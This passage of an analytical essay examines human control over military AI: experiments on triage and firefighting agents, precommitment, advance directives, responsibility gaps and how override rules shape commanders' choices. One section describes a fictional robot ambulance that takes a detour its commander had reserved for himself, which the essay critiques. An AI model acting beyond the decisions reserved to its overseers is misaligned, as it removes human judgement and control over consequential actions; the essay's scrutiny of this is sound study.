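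### Patients, beds and rules set beforehand

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who also work at TNO, came closer to testing criteria set beforehand. They had 21 people without medical training play a physician during a pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, with only three intensive care beds and six ordinary beds available. Participants did one round alone. In the other three, a software agent either gave them information and advice, shared the patients with them, or made all the decisions by rules that included the participant's own stated values.

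These rules worked rather like a small goal function. Each participant said whether a patient's age, sex, family situation and profession should count, and in which direction. The agent gave each patient 1 to 3 points for symptom severity, and added or subtracted up to 1 point in total for fitness and the social factors. As long as beds were free, patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care, those with at least 2 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

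Suppose a patient has severe symptoms and is neutral on everything else. She scores 3 and gets an intensive care bed. But if the participant had said that married people with children at home should have priority, a patient with the same symptoms and no children would lose 0.2 points, score 2.8 and go to the ward. The participant had only answered two short questions about family situation. The designers decided how many points the answers were worth and where the cut-offs lay, and the participant may never have imagined that someone could lose a bed because of an answer.

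Van den Bosch and colleagues measured three components of human control. Subjective control is how much people feel in charge, which the researchers assessed with questionnaires. Normative control is how well people's decisions follow external guidelines, which an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged in this study. Moral control is how well the decisions match the person's own values.

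Participants reported the lowest moral load in the round where the agent decided by rules set beforehand. This supports the TNO researchers' 2019 claim that such an arrangement would relieve that load, at least for lay people in a simulation. Participants also liked this arrangement least and found it the least believable.

The decisions did not get better, however. They followed the guidelines about as often as when people worked alone, and less often than in the two rounds where the human and the agent worked together. More patients also survived in those rounds. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that participants looked ahead, for example by sending a very ill but fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive care bed for someone worse. The agent scored each patient separately and did not plan ahead. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it illustrates how rules that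 seem reasonable for each case can still work badly for a series of them.

The experiment shows that participants felt less moral load, but not whether they would have taken less care, so we cannot tell whether the change was a healthy relief or a moral buffer. Once the agent had its rules, participants could no longer influence its decisions, so even a careless participant could not have made them worse. Van den Bosch and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an agent's decisions despite instructions to stay critical. That is closer to a buffer, but it still concerns attitudes more than conduct.

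The participants did not report feeling significantly less in control when the agent made every decision. A commander could likewise feel in control of a machine he hardly influences, so his own assurance that he is in control is weak evidence for the fifth premise.

The measure of moral control failed, as the decisions showed no relation to participants' stated values in any round, even when the agent used those values in its calculations. This may be partly because symptom severity counted for far more than any social factor. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their method of asking for values in the abstract, without scenes that might prompt emotion or reflection. A legislator who used a questionnaire to gather values for a goal function could face the same problem.

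### When people take decisions back

A machine can also choose which decisions to leave to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 participants, mostly young adults with university degrees, who searched a simulated burning building with two robots. Each robot predicted the moral sensitivity of every decision on a scale from 0 to 6. If the score was below the robot's threshold, the robot made the decision. Otherwise it passed the decision to the human, who could also take decisions back from the robot or hand them to it.

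For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a badly injured victim, the score started at 6.47 and fell by 0.05 for every minute before the building might collapse. It fell further if the temperature was safe or the victim was close to the source of the fire. If neither applied and 40 minutes remained, the score was 6.47 − 0.05 × 40 = 4.47. The robot with a threshold of 3.5 passed this decision to the human, while the one with a threshold of 5 made it alone. The numbers in the formula came from 54 people's answers to a survey that the researchers had prepared with firefighters.

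The first robot passed 71 per cent of its decisions to the human and the second passed 19 per cent, yet only 53 per cent of the participants noticed any difference. They worked with the robots for up to a quarter of an hour each, and the robots announced who would make each decision. An officer might similarly fail to notice that a software update had changed how often a system passed decisions to him.

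Participants gave the less autonomous robot more moral trust, meaning they considered it more ethical and sincere, and agreed more with how it divided the decisions. They did not consider it significantly more or less competent. They also scored higher on human control with this robot, but part of that difference may come from the scoring. The researchers measured five aspects of control, including whether participants intervened at the right moments, and used the lowest as the overall score. Participants could score perfectly on the intervention aspect without ever intervening if they had the less autonomous robot, but had to take back some decisions to score well with the more autonomous one. This is arguably fair, because a machine that decides more by itself needs a more alert supervisor.

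Verhagen and colleagues also varied the explanations. Some participants saw how much each fact had contributed to the sensitivity score, others saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, and the rest received no additional information. Those who saw the consequences took back more decisions than the other two groups, especially the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot would have kept. One participant explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

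The way a machine presents a decision affects how much people judge for themselves. An officer who reads that a strike has a score of +10 may let it proceed. If he reads instead that three patients in the clinic will probably be hurt, he may want to decide for himself. The second message would keep him using his own judgement, but would also bring back some of the moral pressure the goal function was meant to remove.

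### Why the results differ

The Australian cadets largely disregarded the machine, while about half of the American cadets shifted toward their adviser's view. One difference is that the Australians could look at the evidence themselves. They watched the stranger on video and were usually confident in what they saw, even when they were wrong. The Americans had only a written dilemma. Commanders are often somewhere in between. Captain Rogers on the Vincennes could not see the airliner and depended on his crew and displays. A commander in that position has less evidence with which to contradict a machine than a gunner watching a video.

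The effect of a machine's answer also depends on whether people trust it. The Australian researchers told their cadets that the labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first visible mistake. A real system would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so its users might trust it too readily. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with labels that are right 80 per cent of the time.

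An officer who scrutinises a machine's answers can do worse than one who always accepts them. In a hypothetical example, the machine is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the officer alone is right in 80. If he always follows the machine, he is right in 95 cases. If he catches two of its five errors but wrongly overrules it in four other cases, he is right in 93. His veto improves the results only if he can tell the machine's errors from its correct answers, and a general warning to be sceptical does not teach him how to do this.

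People may also trust a machine's competence without trusting its morals. Tossell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated artificial advice as more capable than human advice but considered humans more morally trustworthy. An officer might therefore accept that a machine has identified a fighter but reject the weight it gives to people living nearby. This is hard to do when a goal function combines both judgements in a single score. Moral distrust may be weak, however. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a study by Textor and colleagues in which people retained some trust in an artificial teammate after it had recommended something unethical.

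Little of this research involved serious time pressure. Some Australian cadets found the 20-second clips too long and felt no urgency. The triage participants faced a rapid stream of patients but said they did not feel too rushed. Under real pressure an officer has less time to check a machine, so he might rely on it more. Or he might fall back on his own habits instead, as people sometimes do with unfamiliar equipment. The TNO researchers designed their proposal for use under such pressure, but these experiments show little about which response to expect.

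The participants also risked nothing by disagreeing, whereas TNO's commander might have to defend a veto in court. He could therefore approve a plan he thinks is wrong, which would look like automation bias to an observer. Training him to be more sceptical would not help, because he is already sceptical and has decided complying is safer.

### An experiment with commanders

None of these four experiments compares commanders who have criteria set beforehand with commanders who do not, which is the comparison needed to assess the proposal. The triage experiment has the right structure, but its participants were lay people. The two military experiments used cadets, few of whom would have commanded anyone in combat, and neither tested a goal function.

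A better experiment would put experienced officers through realistic targeting decisions and assign them at random to three groups. The first would decide as officers do now, the second would have the legislator's criteria on paper, and the third would have a machine that applied the same criteria and recommended an action. The second group matters because the criteria might help even if the machine adds nothing, and an army could print them far more cheaply than it could build the machine.

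The researchers would plant some errors in the facts and others in the weights. They would then count how many people each group wrongly attacked and how many it wrongly spared, and ask the officers how much pressure they felt. If the officers with the machine felt less pressure and caught fewer planted errors than those with paper, critics would have good evidence of a harmful moral buffer. If they felt less pressure and made fewer mistakes of both kinds, the proposal would look much stronger.

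### Lasting loss of skill

Even that experiment would provide little evidence about moral deskilling, because it would end within days. Dobos and colleagues describe ethical decision-making as the skill of noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, reaching an overall judgement and acting on it. They expect this skill to waste away without practice, as muscles do. The comparison is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. The Australian session lasted about 20 minutes, and the firefighting study took about an hour.

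The American cadets worked with their advisers for three months, long enough for habits to form. At the end, before they received any advice on the dilemma, cadets with a robot adviser and those with a human one gave very similar answers. But every cadet had an adviser, and the researchers did not give them the same dilemma at the start, so the experiment would not have revealed whether the advice had weakened both groups' judgement equally.

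The results with the pre-instructed triage agent were weaker because participants had no chance to use their skills, not because of deskilling. The three rounds with an agent came in random order, so many participants did better in a later round, soon after that agent had decided everything for them.

Whether commanders would lose their moral skill depends partly on how they acquire it. Few officers order lethal strikes often enough to learn mainly from real ones. They also learn from exercises, courses and stories about other people's decisions, and an army could keep all of these while using a machine in operations. Junior officers may be at greater risk. The experienced British infantrymen, who relied less on rules than new soldiers did, presumably developed their judgement by making hard decisions. Officers who have always had a machine may never develop that judgement, and a test that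 measured only decline would miss this.

Writing a goal function might give some people useful practice, because a team that argues about how many soldiers' injuries equal one refugee's has to think carefully about what it values. But only a few officers would sit on such a team, and the work would mostly train them to state weights at a desk. A commander also has to notice within minutes when the situation differs from the one the team had in mind.

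A commander would most need his own judgement when the machine encountered a situation outside its model and returned control to him. If the machine handled all the ordinary cases, he would face only the unusual ones, with less practice than commanders have now. An army could check for this problem fairly cheaply by testing its officers every year without the machine and comparing them with officers in a unit that had not yet received one.

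## Does judgement exercised beforehand still count as the commander's?

A commander may keep all his moral skill and still have no chance to use it, because other people have settled the decision before he faces it. Under the fifth premise, this is acceptable because humans have still exercised judgement, only earlier. The claim concerns agency and responsibility as well as psychology. It depends on whether an earlier judgement can cover a later attack, and on whose judgement it was.

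### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He begs, and they row on. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. The decision to sail on is clearly his, though he would have reversed it during the song if he could.

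Binding yourself makes sense if you can foresee that your later judgement will be worse, your considered values will stay the same, and you know the circumstances well enough to pick a course in advance. Ulysses met all these conditions. The goddess Circe had told him what the Sirens' song would do to him, he never wanted to die on the rocks, and the right course was the same whatever he heard.

A commander's position is less clear. Suppose he makes a plan, and let q be the chance that circumstances turn out to make it wrong. If he remains free, there is a chance b that he abandons a plan that is still right, and a chance c that he abandons one that has become wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, binding him is better when:

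(1 − q)b > qc

Ulysses was almost certain to abandon his plan if left free (b close to 1), and the plan was almost certain to still fit (q close to 0). For a commander, take invented values. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a plan that still fits (b = 0.1) and a 50 per cent chance of abandoning one that no longer does (c = 0.5). If the chance that the plan no longer fits is 10 per cent (q = 0.1), binding him to it prevents a mistake in 9 per cent of cases and causes one in 5 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, binding him prevents a mistake in 8 per cent of cases and causes one in 10 per cent. Somewhere between these two values of q, binding him starts to cause more mistakes than it prevents.

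War partly meets the condition of foreseeable weakness. An officer can predict that he will be tired, or that he may want revenge after losing men, and a rule made beforehand could protect him from both. But there is little evidence that commanders are generally over-cautious, and the worst mistakes aboard the Vincennes and over Kabul were about facts, so binding a commander to fixed values would not have corrected them.

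Stable values are harder to assess. An officer who refuses to carry out a planned strike after seeing children may be giving in to emotion, or he may have understood for the first time what the plan involved. One test is whether he would still endorse the change of mind once he was calm again. Ulysses would not have endorsed his wish to be untied after the Sirens were behind him, but the officer might well endorse his refusal. Binding himself in advance would prevent either kind of change, so a commander should do it only where he is confident that a change of mind would be a weakness.

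War rarely takes place in known circumstances, partly because the enemy works to change them. Medicine offers some evidence that planning ahead is hard even without an enemy. Since the 1970s, patients have written advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they can no longer decide for themselves. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reports that these directives have been of some use, including for dementia patients, but also cites extensive evidence that they are not linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and patients and doctors rarely manage to discuss enough of the possibilities.

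Devitt hopes that machines will be easier, because people can restrict what a machine does and it will not depart from the agreement. Both properties help with a narrow task, but a machine that cannot depart from the agreement is less useful when the plan has become wrong.

### When somebody else ties the knots

Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast, whereas under the TNO proposal the legislator sets the ethical weights and the commander has to accept them. If the crew had tied Ulysses up against his will, they might have saved his life, but the decision to sail on would have been theirs. Similarly, the judgement expressed in the weights would be the legislator's.

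The commander writes the mission goal function within the legislator's limits, and to that extent he binds himself. This holds only while he remains in command. If a mission outlasts his posting, his successor inherits weights that someone else chose. The successor could rewrite them, but he may not find the time before something goes wrong.

So the fifth premise can be true of humans in general but false of the commander. Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the proposal, and that officers already obey rules of engagement they did not write. That is fair, but an officer following a written rule still has to decide what it means in the case before him, and a goal function leaves much of that interpretation to the machine.

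If the judgement belongs to the legislator, the legislator should also have to answer for it. But in the 2019 design by Elands, Huizing and colleagues, the legislator chooses how much a civilian's life should count, yet it answers mainly to its own voters and is not among those who must explain themselves to the courts.

### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a decision made before launch can be fully the user's own, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He calls a machine "will-extending" if a competent user decides on an outcome and uses the machine to bring it about, as people do when they set a thermostat. He calls it "will-offloading" if people hand the decision itself over to the machine.

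One of Wood's examples is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square can keep the weapon away from building sites, launch it at night when few bulldozers are out, and set it to switch off after an hour. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the soldier was in control and took a known risk. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

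This is convincing for the tank hunter because the soldier has already made the moral decision to accept the destruction of any tank in that square, and the machine only has to recognise one. A goal function would leave more to the machine. Suppose the tanks are parked beside an inhabited farmhouse. The machine compares the gain from destroying them with the expected harm to the family, and fires. The commander set the value of a tank, but he may never have considered whether to attack one parked beside a family's home.

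A simple test is to ask the commander before launch what the machine might hit and what it might sacrifice to hit it. For the tank hunter, he can give a short and nearly complete answer. For a broad goal function, he may only be able to say that the machine will do whatever scores best. The TNO design improves his answer by letting him query the machine about hypothetical scenarios. The more of its trade-offs he has seen and accepted, the more reasonable it is to call the result his judgement.

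Another of Wood's examples shows a limit of his argument, perhaps unintentionally. A man has a smart thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable. A colleague who could fall ill in a cold room visits his office, and the thermostat cools it because the man is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says the man controlled the thermostat and simply failed in his duty to his colleague. That seems right about who is responsible, but nobody considered whether the room should be cold for that visitor. The fifth premise is that somebody did judge the outcome, and a person can be responsible for an outcome he never judged.

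Wood is more worried about decision support, which he considers a typical kind of will-offloading. The machine makes its recommendation first, so it has already influenced the human by the time he joins in. He says good design and training can reduce this, but people who simply defer to the machine control nothing, even if they approve every strike. On this view, the commander in the TNO procedure extends his will when he sets the mission goals, but may hand it over when the machine presents its chosen plan for his approval.

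Van Diggelen and colleagues give a clear example of prior control, in which people make the moral decision in advance. Before a surveillance flight, someone decides that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone then follows that rule. The person has settled the conflict between inspecting the area thoroughly and respecting people's privacy. A drone that weighed those two values itself at each village would be a harder case. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that if all of a machine's values came from humans, we might call its decisions indirectly human-controlled, which is a much weaker claim than saying the commander made them.

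Eight soldiers also tried working with a simulated robot in a virtual reality laboratory. Some said that human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. The soldiers also said that they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. This is slight evidence, because there were only eight soldiers and the robot was unarmed, but it suggests that making decisions beforehand will not satisfy soldiers unless they can also see what the robot does afterwards.

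### Directives that the commander signs

Devitt proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, modelled on medical advance directives. A directive would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, list the types of mission it may carry out, and record the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which behaviour the commander has authorised.

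The commander prepares the machine's objectives with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation. In simulation, they slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow, such as a defence against cyber attacks, and go through its decisions one by one. They speed up a system that spends days crossing an ocean. Either way, the commander sees the machine's choices at a pace that lets him think about them.

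For Devitt, a commander is morally responsible only if he is free to decide, knows the relevant circumstances and is able to act as he intends. If somebody gave him only part of the information to suit their own agenda, the directive would not really express his decision, just as a misinformed patient has not really consented. A general ethical function meets these conditions poorly, because the commander neither writes it nor chooses when it applies. A directive for a particular system and mission type can meet them much better.

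A directive takes time to prepare, so it suits a planned operation or a repeated task such as defending a base. Colonel K. could not have spent days simulating the case of two tankers on a sandbank. He could have used a directive written earlier for urgent air strikes in general, but the more situations it covered, the less it would have settled about this one.

Devitt also leaves open whether the person who signs the directive would command the operation. She suggests that the more senior commander should accept ultimate responsibility for the system with only a suitable summary of its key decision points. Senior officers often work this way, but the comparison with medicine gives reason for concern, because a medical directive carries more legal weight when the patient understood the details and had sustained conversations with the doctors.

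### A detour without permission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the phrase from Devitt but base it on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. They want to treat the machine as such a subordinate, acting on its own initiative within the purpose and limits a commander states.

In one fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. On an hour's journey, that would be just over four minutes, against a limit of three. The vehicle reports this, but the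 message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a commander would expect from a good human subordinate. The decision is sensible, since waiting by the tree would have left the soldier bleeding. But no human had judged the detour when the vehicle took it. The commander had reserved that choice for himself and approved it only afterwards. If the vehicle had been choosing whether to fire, his approval would have come too late for anyone it hit. He could have added an instruction for lost messages, but only because he could foresee losing contact.

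The comparison with a subordinate is also incomplete. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders can explain himself, and a court can punish him, but when a machine exceeds its orders, the commander has to answer for an initiative that was not his. Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the military unit as a whole, supported by its doctrine and controls. This fits how armies work but makes it harder to say whose judgement the unit acted on.

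### Who is to blame when everyone did their job?

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be held to account. In 2023 Elands and colleagues named it as the first challenge in keeping humans in control of military AI. The argument that such gaps exist usually starts from the conditions Devitt lists. If the commander could not have known what the machine would do, he is hardly to blame. The programmers may have built exactly what the government ordered, and there is no point in blaming the machine.

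Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They are right that somebody always decides to use the machine, but it does not follow that anyone deserves blame, because everyone in the chain may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

The problem of many hands, which Elands and colleagues recognise in current operations, makes this worse. The enemy commander beside the clinic shows how. The machine recommended the night-time strike because it scored 0.8 × 50 − 10 × 3 = 10. Several people supplied those numbers, and any of them could have stopped the strike by choosing differently:

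| Who supplied the number (invented figures) | Number used | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator: harm per casualty | 10 | 14 | −2 |
| A staff officer: value of the target | 50 | 37 | −0.4 |
| An analyst: chance of killing him | 80% | 55% | −2.5 |
| An engineer: casualties the model forecasts | 3 | 5 | −10 |

Each of these people can truthfully say that he only supplied a number and never decided to injure three patients. But the numbers are on record, so a court could find that the analyst had no basis for 80 per cent and hold him to account. This is an advantage over a staff whose assumptions nobody wrote down. The record does not help if all four numbers were defensible. Then only the commander who approved the strike could have judged it as a whole, and he did so only if he considered the patients as well as the score.

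Ordinary wars have responsibility gaps too. Many of the people killed at Kunduz were blameless, and prosecutors brought no charges against Colonel K. But investigators could judge whether his reasons for ordering that particular strike were good enough. With a goal function, the reasons for a strike may be divided among people who had never heard of the place that was struck.

The opposite injustice can also happen, when a person is blamed for a system he could not really control. Such a person is called a "moral crumple zone" because he takes the blame as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Devitt describes soldiers who lose their freedom to decide and their grasp of the situation because the system has reduced their role, and she does not hold them responsible. A state could close every responsibility gap by declaring the commander liable for whatever the machine does. This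 would give victims somebody to accuse, but it would not turn the machine's choice into the commander's judgement.

### Does every attack need a fresh judgement?

Some critics hold that no earlier decision can be enough. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch, which wants humans to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". On this view, a commander who approved a goal function on Monday has not judged the strike the machine carries out on Thursday.

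Wood objects that such a rule would ban defences that many people accept, including some anti-missile systems. He also points out that in international law an attack can be a larger concerted effort rather than a single shot. If a machine destroys twenty tanks in one map square within an hour, a lawyer might treat that as a single attack, which the commander assessed at launch. A lawyer would find it much harder to say this of twenty strikes across a province over a week, during which villagers may have moved into the area.

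He also says that the law does not require weapons to respond to new moral information. That is true because the law's duties fall on people, so the machine's calculation cannot discharge the duty of those who plan or decide on an attack. Their own assessment has to cover the attack, no matter when they made that assessment. Devitt writes that commanders have a legal obligation to determine for themselves what is proportionate, although courts compare them with a reasonable commander. A commander who has studied the legislator's weights and thinks they are right for this mission may meet that obligation, but one who uses them despite thinking they are wrong seems not to meet it.

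The duty to cancel an attack applies only once a problem becomes apparent, and if the machine works alone, nobody might notice one. A commander should not be able to escape the duty by arranging not to look. So even if an earlier judgement is enough to start an attack, the duty of precaution may still require someone to watch it where feasible.

Wood and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Those limits would allow a goal function for one short mission in a known area, but they are hard to reconcile with an ethical function meant for any type of operation, unless the commander adds tight limits for each operation.

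### What governments ask for

Official policies leave room for judgement exercised beforehand but do not specify how much is enough. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Wood reports, trained operators must be able to understand a system, see its status, and activate and deactivate its functions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the requirement for human judgement presumably does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

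The ICRC asks for more than judgement exercised beforehand. In 2021 it called for effective human supervision, with the means to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under that policy, a goal function could still direct a defence against missiles or drones, but it could not select insurgents as targets.

At the United Nations, states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their group of experts has dropped the phrase "meaningful human control", and its May 2025 draft uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood thinks some states probably found the older phrase too political. Under the draft, a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it, and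 a responsible chain of command should operate it. The draft was not binding, and states could still change or reject the wording before or at the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

Written weights would help with tracing and explaining, since anyone with access could repeat the calculation and see why the machine ranked one plan above another. They would help less with predictability, because a commander can know all the weights and still not foresee which situations the machine will meet. The terms "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" don't specify whether a judgement made last month is still good enough today.

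### Who must answer for overriding the machine?

In the design by Elands and colleagues, a commander who vetoes or aborts the machine's plan may have to answer in court for disregarding the limits others set. Ulysses similarly told his crew to tighten the ropes if he asked to be untied.

The rule rightly requires an officer to explain why he ordered a strike that the function forbids. But it is too broad, because it covers every intervention, including a refusal to kill.

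Suppose the machine recommends a strike, and the commander thinks there is a probability p that the recommendation is wrong. Carrying out a wrong strike and cancelling a right one each count as a loss of 10. Having to justify a choice costs him 4 in worry, time and risk to his career, even if he turns out to be right. (The figures are invented.) If he must justify only overrides, complying has an expected cost of 10p, and overriding costs 10(1 − p) + 4. He overrides when the first is larger than the second, which means when p is above 0.70. The other rules give different thresholds:

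| What he must justify | He overrides if p is above | Where the pressure goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | Towards neither choice |
| Overriding only | 0.70 | Towards accepting the machine's answer |
| Complying only | 0.30 | Towards rejecting the machine's answer |
| Both | 0.50 | Towards avoiding the decision |

If the commander accurately estimates that ten recommended strikes are each 60 per cent likely to be wrong, but must justify only overriding a recommendation, he lets all ten go ahead and about six are wrong. If he had nothing to justify, he would cancel all ten, about four of them wrongly. If he must justify only following a recommendation, he cancels all ten even when each is 40 per cent likely to be wrong, and about six should have gone ahead.

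A rule that only overrides need justifying therefore moves moral pressure from officers who agree with the machine to officers who disagree, rather than removing it. Commanders will be as cautious or as aggressive as the legislator's weights make the machine, so the rule does not consistently produce the boldness the TNO researchers wanted. If the machine recommends holding fire, for example, the rule discourages a commander from attacking.

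The TNO design is less one-sided than the second row of the table, because a commander can also have to answer for an unlawful strike he approved. But he would have a strong defence, since the legislator set the values, the machine explained the plan, and he followed it. An officer who refused the plan would have only his own reasons, perhaps formed in a few seconds. Devitt suggests that people whose machines act faster than they can follow may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, for fear of being blamed. She cites no experiment, but the suggestion is plausible.

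Faulty machines make the commander's position worse. The design lets him abort if the machine departs from the function, and he should have nothing to fear from doing so. But in the moment he may not be able to tell a malfunction from a correct plan that looks terrible. If he aborts and the machine turns out to have followed the function, then he, not the machine, has disregarded the limits.

Making the commander justify both choices restores the threshold of 0.50, but it also makes either choice more work. He may ask a superior to decide, wait until the target has gone, or stop using the machine. The written justifications could also become a formality. If he receives 50 recommendations a day and spends five minutes justifying each decision, he will write for more than four hours a day, and after a week his reasons will probably all look the same.

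Reviewers could examine a random sample instead. If they select one in ten approvals and one in ten overrides, the expected cost of either choice falls from 4 to 0.4 and the threshold stays at 0.50. The rates have to be equal, because if reviewers examine every override but only one approval in ten, the threshold rises to 0.68, almost as high as if they never reviewed approvals.

Commanders could instead be required to give reasons when they use force but not when they hold fire, whatever the machine recommended. This fits the law, which restricts attacks and seldom demands them, but it would make commanders more cautious, and the TNO researchers would presumably object. They could keep their own rule for officers who go beyond what the function allows and drop it for those who do less. An officer who approved a strike could then have refused without having to defend himself in court, so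 his approval would be better evidence that he had judged the strike for himself.

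## Should the burden of the decision be lifted?

If engineers built a machine that decided about attacks as well as a good commander does, handing it the decision would cause no extra deaths and might spare the commander considerable strain. Whether that would be a gain depends partly on how much these decisions harm the people who make them.

### Moral injury

Researchers call the lasting form of this harm moral injury. Jonathan Shay, an American psychiatrist, coined the term because he thought post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not adequately explain what had happened to the Vietnam veterans he treated. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, distinguishes the two by their symptoms. Both can involve guilt, shame and a loss of trust. But PTSD also brings fear-based reactions, such as flashbacks and being easily startled, while people with moral injury tend to feel sorrow, regret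 and alienation.

*Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* compares two widely cited definitions. Shay defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right, by someone with legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues defined it as the lasting harm people suffer after they commit, witness or fail to prevent acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs. A machine that took over a commander's decision might protect him from blaming himself for it, but it would do little for a soldier whose commanders had betrayed him.

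Nobody knows exactly how common moral injury is. The same comparison estimates that about 5 to 25 per cent of soldiers develop feelings of shame, guilt, betrayal or anger after a deployment. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* used a stricter test, a cut-off score on a questionnaire. Of its Swedish veterans, 504 (26 per cent) remembered a morally challenging situation, but only eight of those 504 scored high enough to indicate moral injury. That is 1.6 per cent of the 504, and about 0.4 per cent of the whole sample if nobody else had it. Soldiers who had killed more people might well have scored higher, since *Moral Injury and COVID‐Related Stress Among Post‐9/11 Veterans* reports a direct association between harming civilians and moral injury.

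Many of the events that can cause moral injury are not the sufferer's own decisions. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* pooled studies of several occupations, including soldiers, health workers and teachers, and found that 31 per cent of people had violated their own moral standards, 48 per cent had seen others do wrong, and 46 per cent had experienced betrayal. These figures measure exposure, so they do not show which kind of event does the most damage. Soldiers also often blame themselves and others at the same time. A goal function could therefore remove at most the part of the harm that comes from making the decision. None of these studies looked separately at commanders who had ordered attacks.

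The Swedish veterans' accounts include several cases of people who wanted to help and could not. According to one veteran, a unit prepared to rescue a police post under attack but did not go because the commanders were doubtful and afraid. This gives the TNO researchers some unexpected support, because if those commanders were over-cautious, their caution may have harmed their own soldiers as well as the policemen.

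A correct decision can also morally injure the person who makes it. According to *From active duty to activism*, a paper on Israeli veterans, most of the acts that soldiers may later suffer over are ethically permissible killings, such as those in self-defence. Better decisions alone would therefore not prevent all moral injury, which strengthens the case for taking people out of the decision altogether.

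### Is relief something an army owes its commanders?

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that the burden should be lifted. He starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and extends it to psychological harm and to moral risk, meaning the risk of becoming blameworthy. He concludes that a state fighting a just war ought to use a machine that complies with the law of war as well as the average human-controlled weapon does, because it spares soldiers these risks.

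To show that moral risk matters by itself, Riesen imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes in secret. The commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks culpability, like pain, becomes disproportionately worse as it increases, so it is better to spread it across more people.

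Suppose, using invented figures, that the strike is wrong, the commander carries 11 units of culpability, and the burden equals the square of the culpability. His burden is 11² = 121. If all 11 panel members vote for the strike and carry one unit each, their total burden is only 11 × 1² = 11. But culpability may not divide evenly among them. Somebody who votes to kill three civilians without good reason is arguably about as blameworthy as somebody who orders it alone. If each member carries 4 units, the total burden is 11 × 4² = 176, which is worse than the commander's 121. The panel also consists entirely of people, so the example supports shared decisions at least as well as it supports machines.

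Riesen has a better point about fairness. Young adults carry much of the moral burden of wars they did not choose, and he wants to move it up the chain of command and on to governments and manufacturers. Strawser and fellow philosopher Michael Robillard similarly argue that a society exploits soldiers if it imposes on them moral choices they are not equipped to make. However, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser see this as a reason to recruit people who can make such choices, and deny that it favours machines without moral feelings. The complaint is also weaker for a senior commander, whom the army presumably promoted partly for his judgement.

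Relief might also improve later decisions. Alexander lists anger, aggression and reduced trust among the signs of moral injury, and an officer still suffering from last month's strike could judge the next one badly, by attacking too readily or by refusing to attack. This is plausible, but the triage experiment showed that a lower moral load does not always come with better decisions.

### Would commanders actually feel relieved?

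Alexander doubts that the burden should be lifted. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We expect the driver to feel terrible and would worry about him if he didn't. Alexander thinks an operator whose machine unlawfully kills civilians may feel the same, even if he could not have prevented it. A company commander already feels responsible for what a marine does out of the commander's sight.

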